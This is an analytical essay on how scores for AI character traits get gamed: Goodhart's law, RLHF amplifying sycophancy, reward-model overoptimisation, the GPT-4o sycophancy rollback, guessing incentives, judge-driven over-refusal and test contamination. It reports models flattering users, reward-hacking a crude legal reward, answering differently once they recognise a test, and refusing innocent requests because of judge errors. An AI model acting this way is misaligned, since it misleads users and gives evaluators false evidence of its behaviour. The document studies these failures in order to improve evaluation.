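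In one classroom example, an hour of study adds 2 to a student's test mark and 2 to their homework mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If the teacher grades only one of the two, the student will cheat, because cheating raises that mark faster than study does. But matching the gains from an hour of study on both marks takes two-thirds of an hour of each kind of cheating, or an hour and twenty minutes in total, so a teacher who weights the two marks properly can make study the best choice. If cheating added 5 instead of 3, matching those gains would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would make study the best choice.

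A tester could use the same idea by scoring sycophancy once on single replies and once on long conversations in which the user pushes back. Teaching the model to be honest should raise both scores. The frank-sounding phrase might raise only the first, and a habit of stubbornly repeating the original answer might raise only the second. But if one language model judges both tests and rewards the phrase in both, the phrase raises both scores and the second test adds no protection. The tester needs tests with different weaknesses, which may be harder to arrange than a larger number of tests.

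Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards better results can induce the desired work, a simple weighted sum can too, so a more complex formula for combining the scores won't fix a bad set of tests. They assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each result, which a tester can't know about a trick nobody has thought of yet.

Their fixed budget resembles the second case above, in which the two kinds of work compete fully. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to a broader family of costs, to people who may not fully understand the rule, and to pass-or-fail decisions. In the first case, a pass mark only determines when the developer stops. The developer still minimises its costs for any given score by putting in g units of display for every unit of trait work, as under a steady reward.

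### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In the multitask model, the developer knows which effort improves the trait and which only raises the score. Scores can also diverge from traits without anyone intending to deceive. The four categories that *EvalSafetyGap* takes from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) include both cases.

The *regressional* version comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest honesty score. If the true differences between versions and the measurement errors follow bell curves of equal width, a version that scores six points above average will on average be only three points more honest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

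The *extremal* version arises when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. Among ordinary chatbots, those that admit uncertainty more often may well be more honest. But a developer that maximises an uncertainty score could end up with a model that hedges even about well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water.

The damage from this kind of over-optimisation depends on the judge's worst mistakes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are more common. For example, if a judge occasionally gives a very high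 mark to a terrible reply, a developer that searches hard enough for high marks will find many such replies.

In the *causal* version, someone intervenes on the measure and breaks its connection to the goal. For example, models that admit mistakes may also be honest about other things because careful training produced both habits. A developer that adds ten thousand examples of admitting mistakes may then raise the score for that habit without making the model more honest in other ways, even if the developer sincerely believes it is teaching honesty.

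The *adversarial* version involves someone with different aims. One form is the *cobra effect*, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. An AI vendor with a bonus for political neutrality might discover that the judge mostly compares the lengths of two answers, and pad the shorter one, which is e2 in the multitask model.

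Similar worries apply to measures of AI capability, not just character. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic's Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, found that developers could easily game a proposed limit on AI development based on perplexity (how well a model predicts text). This was one of three drawbacks Kaplan reportedly found in the proposal.

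The four versions need different remedies. A tester can reduce the noise in an honesty score by asking more questions, but that won't stop a vendor from padding its answers if the judge still gives padded answers higher scores.

### The case for publishing scores

Supporters of public behaviour scores expect developers to improve capability without them, because customers pay for it. But commercial incentives can favour sycophancy, and users can't easily tell which chatbot flatters most. A public score gives users that information, which gives developers a reason to reduce sycophancy. It also makes that work easier, because engineers can check whether a change helped.

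This argument holds in the first case of the multitask model, because a developer with no other reason to reduce sycophancy does nothing about it when b is 0 and something when b is positive, even if the judge is easy to fool. In the second case, it holds only if g is below 1. Supporters usually want a score that is clearly connected to bad outcomes for users, which means they want a low g.

The traits that most need a public score are likely to be the ones developers have most reason to fake, because the same conflict of interest creates both the need for a score and the reason to fake it. If flattery earns money, m is negative. In the first case, now with m = −0.2 and g = 1, public pressure produces only display until b reaches 0.2. At b = 0.3, the developer puts 0.1 into reducing sycophancy and 0.3 into looking less sycophantic. A model that merely sounds frank can go on flattering its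 users, so display lets the developer keep the revenue it would lose through real improvement.

That isn't a good reason to abandon public scores, since an improvement of 0.1 is better than none. But it does suggest spending more on a judge for sycophancy than on one for a trait customers already reward. The engineers' need for a number is partly separate from the question of public scores, because a developer can use a private score to improve its model without public pressure. The engineers can also use that private score to check whether yesterday's trick worked.

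### Cars that saved fuel in the laboratory

Older industries offer some evidence on how firms divide their effort once a score starts to cost them money. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) studied the official fuel-consumption ratings of European cars, which come from a laboratory test. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on these ratings. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured by the same test, and began to enforce it in 2012. Several countries also tied car taxes to emissions. Manufacturers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their fleets unchanged.

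Test facilities funded by the manufacturers measured each car's fuel consumption on a kind of treadmill. The rules were loose enough that manufacturers could tape over the seams in the bodywork, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the test's series of speeds.

Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to find out how much fuel the cars used on the road. Their final sample covered 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers, who entered their odometer reading whenever they bought fuel. Reynaert and Sallee divided the fuel by the distance to get each car's actual consumption. The *performance gap* was the percentage by which this exceeded the official rating.

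The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption rose from around 12% for the oldest cars in the sample to almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 cars to less than 4 for 2014 cars. On-road consumption fell much less, from 6.5 litres for 2008 cars to 5.9 for 2014 cars. The gap grew for all ten of the brands with the most data, and the trend remained after controlling for car model, fuel type, driving distance and time of year. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent fuel savings since the policy began were false.

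The other 35% allows a rough check on the multitask model. In the first case, the real share of any gain in the score is 1/(1 + g²), so a share of 35% implies that g is about 1.4. In the second case, a g of 1.4 would have produced no real gain, so the carmakers look more like the first case. Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, similarly attributes a 14% drop in emission ratings to both new technology and gaming. Part of the 35% may not be due to the policy, however. Cars might have become somewhat more efficient without it, and because it covered all the manufacturers at once, there was no exempt group for comparison.

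Car buyers may have gained from the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming made the rules cheaper to meet, and the resulting lower prices helped buyers more than the misleading ratings hurt them. Those savings came partly from doing less to protect the climate. Sycophancy scores are usually meant to protect the user, and only a very large discount would make up for losing an emergency fund to sycophantic advice.

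The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. Fuel purchases and odometer readings show how much fuel a car uses, but no equivalent record shows how honest a chatbot has been. The tape also comes off before anyone buys the car, whereas a phrase trained into a model can reach every user, which may make display in AI easier to notice and more annoying. The incentives differ in size because neither the Chinese standard nor Gray Swan's ranking sets a fine, let alone one of €1,250 per car. The European figures are therefore a poor guide to how strongly AI developers will respond.

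### Chicago's school tests

Schools are a closer parallel in one respect, because what they try to produce is also hard to define. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002) examines the Chicago public schools, which introduced high-stakes testing in 1996. The new policy made many low-scoring pupils repeat a year.

The study covered pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades from 1993 to 2000. According to Jacob's account in Education Next, *High Stakes in Chicago*, results going back to 1990 made it possible to separate a sudden change in 1996 from earlier trends. Comparisons with other cities in Illinois and the Midwest helped rule out state and national policies as the cause.

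Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable gains. Jacob attributes the rise largely to test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made some repeat a year before the policy required it, and spent less time on science and social studies, where the stakes were low. Opponents of test-based pay had predicted this last response.

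Placing weak pupils in special education raises the average score if their results no longer count, even though no one has learned more. A developer can get the same effect by dropping a troublesome type of question from its own test. Rewards can also lead to outright cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

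Chicago doesn't seem to have been a special case. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared state tests with a low-stakes national test and found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

Pupils are an imperfect comparison for language models, however. They may not try very hard on an exam that has no consequences, so the low-stakes results could understate what Chicago's pupils had learned. A language model doesn't get bored in the same way. A developer can also change its model directly and send the new version to every user, whereas a school can't decide how hard its pupils will work.

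Developers can also learn what scores well much faster than teachers can. A teacher might see one set of exam results a year, while a developer with an automated judge can try thousands of variations in a day and keep whichever scores best. The developer would probably find a weakness in the judge long before a school found one in its exam.

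## Displays that please the judge and costs to unscored traits

Ordinary training on ratings can exploit a judge's weaknesses even if nobody at the company knows about them, because, like a deliberate search, it tries many replies and favours those that score best.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Training a language model against a reward model makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If the raters comparing replies to the restaurant investor preferred the reassuring ones, reassurance becomes more common, whether or not the plan deserved it.

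Most displays begin as real signs of the trait. Kind people often validate other people's feelings, so a judge of warmth may give high marks to a reply that tells an investor "what an exciting plan" and shows no concern for their savings. Honest people admit doubt, so a judge of honesty may reward a model for adding "I could be wrong" to facts it always gets right. Refusing is the correct response to some requests, and a judge of harmlessness will rarely mark a refusal down.

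Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong this effect should be. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. In the idealised solution, the probability of each reply is its original probability multiplied by

e^(βr),

and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reward for the reply and β is the strength of the optimisation.

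Suppose the original model approves the investor's plan 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every approving reply one point more than every correcting one. At β = 1, approval rises to 54%. At β = 2, it rises to 76%. If the original model had approved the plan only 1% of the time, β = 2 would raise that to just 7%, so a model that is already sure of its ground is harder to corrupt. (The percentages are invented.)

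The extra point for approval comes from raters' comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because the agreeing reply feels more supportive or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, since the same misconception then affects both the message and the ratings.

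Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because the model was told which kind of reply to write, this figure doesn't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversation.

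In a second test, Shapira and colleagues sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more honest on the others. This supports both sides of the argument over public scores, because selecting for high reward also improved honesty wherever the model rewarded the right replies.

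A small experiment on legal questions used a much cruder judge and got a more extreme result. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the trained model used about eleven times as many citations and legal terms as before, and its replies were 80% longer. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because it had stopped giving a yes or no. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

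This was partly an artefact of the set-up. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was supposed to put its answer last, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so many answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit. No serious developer would use such a simple reward, but the case shows how completely a display can replace what it was supposed to indicate.

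### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A judge's errors may do little harm at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

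The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the method of sampling n replies and keeping the best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by the time d reaches 10 the whole improvement has gone. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 well.

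Bell-curve noise in the judge can't explain the fall, because it would only shrink the gains. The cause must be another version of Goodhart's law, such as the extremal one. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The setting was artificial because one AI model stood in for human judgement, and the language models were from the GPT-3 generation. Later work has kept the basic pattern and explained more about what controls it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

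√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence itself, or d². Once K is larger than log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes this an expensive problem to solve with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

The same rise and fall appears when the judge is a language model with a written list of criteria, which developers now use widely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and every 20 steps used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers to a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score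 had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge has biases of its own, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores up or down without making them rise and then fall. Yang and colleagues trace much of the problem to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on every prompt with the same tidy opening summary. As a partial remedy, they leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earns points. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, though the score still fell by 16 points from its peak.

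According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), combining several reward models also reduces the problem but doesn't end it, because the models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, though it involved no outside test. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

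OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable replies.

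The thumbs-up button matches the situation Shapira and colleagues warn about, since the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the button.

The pre-launch tests missed the problem for two reasons. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded in training, so a model that had become better at pleasing people was very likely to pass.

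Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers over their impressions. By Sunday 27 April it could see this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody was paying OpenAI for a sycophancy score, so the episode is evidence about judge error, not score pressure. But it may have created some score pressure inside the company. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, also promised training changes to steer the model away from sycophancy. A team that wants to ship a model now has a reason to improve its sycophancy score, which is much better than having no score, provided the test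 is hard to fool. OpenAI also said it would block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good, and a team can't satisfy that rule by training on a number.

### Asking a model about itself

A tester could give the model a personality questionnaire instead of rating its replies, but a model's description of its own character is almost entirely display. Questionnaires are still cheap to run, and psychologists have decades of experience with them.

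In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item test of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and varied how many questions the models saw at once. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its answers shifted towards the socially desirable end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, which would be a very large change in a person.

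The scores seem to have shifted because the longer prompts revealed to the models that they were being tested. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, but reversing their wording cut the shift by roughly half, so part of the shift may have come from a habit of agreeing with whatever statement they were given.

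Those models are now old, and the study compared their answers only with other answers. Newer work compares answers with behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable descriptions of their own traits didn't consistently predict what they did in other tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into about 2,300 situations in which a user asks for advice, and tested 25 models. The models often endorsed statements such as "think before acting" and then recommended the impulsive option.

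More specific questions sometimes predict a model's behaviour better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five with questions about a specific intention, such as how the model planned to respond to social pressure in the coming task, across 11 models. Within one conversation, the stated intention had a correlation of 0.47 with sycophantic behaviour, which is about as high as for such questions in people. On the three tasks that involved deliberate choices, no Big Five trait had a correlation with behaviour above about 0.07.

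The correlation between self-reported and observed sycophancy collapsed when Kocielnik and colleagues asked the questions in one conversation and tested the behaviour in another. The earlier correlation seems to have arisen because the model's answers were still in its context and it stayed consistent with them. A customer's conversation won't normally contain the vendor's questionnaire, so a model's self-reported honesty would provide very little evidence of how it behaves with customers.

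### Warmer models made more mistakes

The display problem concerns the trait that a judge is trying to score, but a reward can also damage a trait that nobody is scoring. In the multitask model, this happens because work on the scored trait and work on the unscored trait compete for a developer's effort. It can also happen because one round of training changes both traits.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models of different sizes: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned models scored much higher on an automatic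 measure of warm language, and human raters also found them warmer.

The researchers then gave the original and warm models four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the replies, and people checked a sample of its marking. The original models had error rates of 4–35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

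The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average effect on plain questions. The harm was largest when the user was sad or mistaken.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
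| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several separate statistical models, so small differences between rows don't mean much. The overall pattern is still worrying, because a sad person with a mistaken belief is the sort of user for whom a developer might want a warm chatbot.

Fine-tuning often has side effects, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

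They also ran standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from an 8.6-point drop in knowledge for the smallest one. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. This makes Maiya and colleagues' finding that persona training hardly changed capability scores less reassuring, because a developer could see the same result after warmth training and still release a model that is more likely to tell a sad user what they want to hear.

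The study doesn't establish that warmth always reduces accuracy. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, large developers use more elaborate training, and nobody in the study was trying to win a contract. Still, it gives buyers good reason to check accuracy whenever they reward warmth, preferably with emotional messages as well as plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide.

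### Grading that rewards guessing

A marking scheme can reward the wrong behaviour even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. Most prominent benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If it is 30% sure of an answer, it can expect 0.3 points from guessing and zero from admitting that it doesn't know.

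Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 30% right. The guesser scores 72 and the candid model scores 60, although the guesser has given users 28 false answers and the candid model none.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model with confidence p can expect

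p − (1 − p)k

from answering. At 30% confidence, that is 0.3 − 0.7k, so guessing stops paying once k is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. If each error costs one point, the guesser scores 44 and the candid model still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, and a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. They want this rule in the main accuracy benchmarks, because adding a separate honesty test would leave many other tests that still reward guessing.

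The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. At a confidence threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so a model that is 85% confident should not answer. That may suit questions about drug doses, but it would be irritating for trivia questions. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model illustrates the opposite error, because its reward did not penalise failing to answer. An honesty score needs to penalise both mistakes, and even a model that is told the penalties can only follow them if its confidence is reasonably accurate.

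### Refusals, and judges who disagree

Harmlessness scores can have the same defect. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe replies but also flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that a type of request sounds alarming but is nearly always innocent, and only 1% of a model's answers to it would be unsafe. The judge would flag about 10.7% of the answers, and more than nine-tenths of those flags would be false alarms. If the judge never flags a refusal, training on this score alone would teach the model to refuse these requests, mostly because of the judge's mistakes.

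This is why a harmlessness score must be paired with an over-refusal score, as the drafters of China's refusal limits evidently recognised. But over-refusal is hard to measure too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, cite earlier work in which a single model refused between 13% and 58% of requests, depending on the over-refusal benchmark. A vendor could therefore make its model look cautious or accommodating by choosing the benchmark. The wide range also makes it hard to tell whether pressure on harmlessness scores has made over-refusal more common.

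Judges disagree just as much about harmful content. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the questions and judges from five safety benchmarks, collected answers from 13 open models, and had every judge assess the answers to every set of questions. Each model answered each question only once, so all the judges assessed the same text. The results for the questions from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, were as follows.

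| Judge | What it looks for | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | a specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | help that breaks a written policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

A model trained to satisfy the first judge would have to refuse nearly everything, but one trained to satisfy the last could discuss a dangerous subject as long as it left out the details. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so a buyer might reasonably expect them to measure the same thing.

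Changing the judge altered the results more than changing the questions did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because the sample was only 13 models. Models at the top and bottom of the rankings mostly stayed there, but those in the middle moved around, and one finance model's rank ranged over nine places out of 13. A ranking would be most useful for these middle models, and their developers also have the most to gain from a favourable choice of judge.

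Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. They ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average for privacy was only 0.29. A general harmlessness score can hide this difference, so a contract that depends on privacy should include a privacy test whose judge has been checked against human judgments.

Some judges also respond to style alone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 study in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This is a clear example of performative display, because a model can easily add an apology without making a dangerous reply any safer.

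A stricter judge may catch more unsafe replies but also wrongly flag more safe ones. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 replies from four Chinese models and compared seven automated judges' verdicts with labels that several models had agreed on and experts had partly checked. On questions that disguised their purpose, no judge was best at both catching unsafe replies and passing safe ones. All seven caught fewer unsafe replies when the question used an acrostic, a text that hides a message in the first letters or characters of its lines.

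Many of the researchers work at iFlytek or a related company, and iFlytek helped draft the Chinese standard. Their results suggest that a provider's choice of software judge could matter a great deal under that standard. A judge that misses disguised harm makes the 90% threshold easier to reach, while one that often raises false alarms pushes a model towards refusals, which the standard limits separately.

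### When a display is good enough

Worrying about this may seem fussy if the model keeps up the display. A hotel guest who gets a friendly welcome every morning doesn't usually ask whether the receptionist means it. Similarly, a chatbot that always sounds kind may give a lonely user everything they wanted from its warmth.

This argument is sometimes right. If a user wants a polite email, the polite wording is the benefit. If the words themselves would do the harm, as with a racial insult, a model that never produces them avoids that harm. The argument is also right about motives. A trait is a matter of behaviour, so a model that reliably gives investors a sound assessment is honest in the relevant sense, whatever is going on inside it.

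But a display usually covers only part of the behaviour, and the user may need the rest. The investor can enjoy an encouraging reply and still lose the emergency fund. The warm models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues had a fairly consistent manner, which people noticed, but their medical answers still contained errors. The people in OpenAI's A/B test apparently liked a model that the company withdrew days later.

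The gap is most dangerous when users can't check the substance themselves. Sahoo and Shenk examined the court cases their legal model cited after training. Every case name they extracted passed an automatic check for whether it looked like a real citation, but the check couldn't establish whether the case existed. A client would also have trouble telling, and might find out only when the opposing lawyer looked up the case.

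## Training and selecting models for the test

A developer can also raise a score without fooling the judge. It can train the model on the test's own questions or similar ones, submit the best-scoring of many versions, or add a filter to the version it submits but not to the one customers use. It is deceptive to knowingly train on leaked questions and present the result as a score on unseen ones, or to add a filter only for the test. Training on similar questions is ordinary preparation and may well improve the trait. Developers also routinely choose between versions, and the best-scoring one may really be better, but its score will mislead people who don't know how many others the developer tried.

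### Leaked questions

*Contamination* means that a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and many tests are on the web.

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of questions it has never seen and 99% of those it has trained on. If a share q of the test was in its training data, its score will be

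0.99q + 0.85(1 − q).

The score reaches 90% once q is about 36%, although the model handles only 85% of new questions well. The Chinese standard doesn't specify how many questions a provider must replace in its monthly updates. With these invented figures, a provider that trained on last month's bank and then replaced half of it would score 92%.

Careful developers search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, cites earlier findings that searches for exact matches alone miss paraphrased test items, and that a model can also learn a test from other datasets derived from it.

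Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer about how much a model's training data overlaps with the test. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and that third parties can't measure it directly without the training data.

Testers can sometimes check indirectly whether a model has memorised the answers. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about companies' annual reports. They answered 77.9% of the questions correctly when a search tool had found the necessary passages, but 12.0% when it hadn't. A model that had memorised the answers would have done well either way. Sycophancy tests have no obvious equivalent, because the right reply to our restaurant investor doesn't depend on a document that the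 tester can withhold.

Contamination is also harder to define for character than for mathematics. A model that remembers the answer to a leaked algebra problem has learned very little algebra. But if a model has seen the restaurant question in training and then warns another user against putting their savings into a bakery, it has learned part of what the tester wanted. How misleading its score is depends on how far that behaviour extends beyond the leaked question.

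### Practising the same kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of practice *training on the test task* and say it is "not a malpractice". It includes adding question-and-answer material to a model's early training, or choosing the training data that leads to the best benchmark results. They object that it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of this training than others.

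Researchers tested 56 models that had not been through post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical ones for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test. Most of the newer models' advantage seems to have come from having already practised this kind of question.

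A further experiment suggests that the newer models were better at multiple choice, and that memorised questions weren't the main cause of their advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage under the usual scoring method, which is based on the answer a model gives the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, the newer models had a large advantage.

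Learning a test's format can also raise a model's score on tests of character. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models on five sets of safety and bias questions. One model scored close to zero on a multiple-choice bias test because it often wrote something like "Okay" instead of choosing a letter. Training it briefly to choose letters would presumably raise its score a lot without making it less biased.

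For capability tests, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This makes sense when the tester wants to know what each model can do once it is familiar with the task. It would work badly for character tests, because a buyer wants to know how the model behaves as sold. Training every candidate on thousands of examples of polite disagreement would erase the differences the buyer wants to see. Practice limited to the answer format would be safer, since it should leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged.

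The same kind of training can also do what supporters of public scores hope for. If a developer trains a model not to flatter users about their business plans, and the model also becomes more honest about poetry and medical symptoms, both the score and the trait have improved. If the improvement is mostly confined to the kinds of question in the test, the developer has done *metric-specific fine-tuning*, which raises a particular score more than it improves behaviour in use. One round of training can do some of each, and even the developer may not know the proportions unless it also tests the model on situations quite unlike those used in training.

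### Preparing for China's test

China offers the clearest case with legal weight, because its standard accepts this sort of practice on a bank of risky questions as a safety measure. The assessment method that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China suggest has assessors check the training records for evidence of safety optimisation and for the test results that followed. A provider with no such records would fail that item, however well its model behaved.

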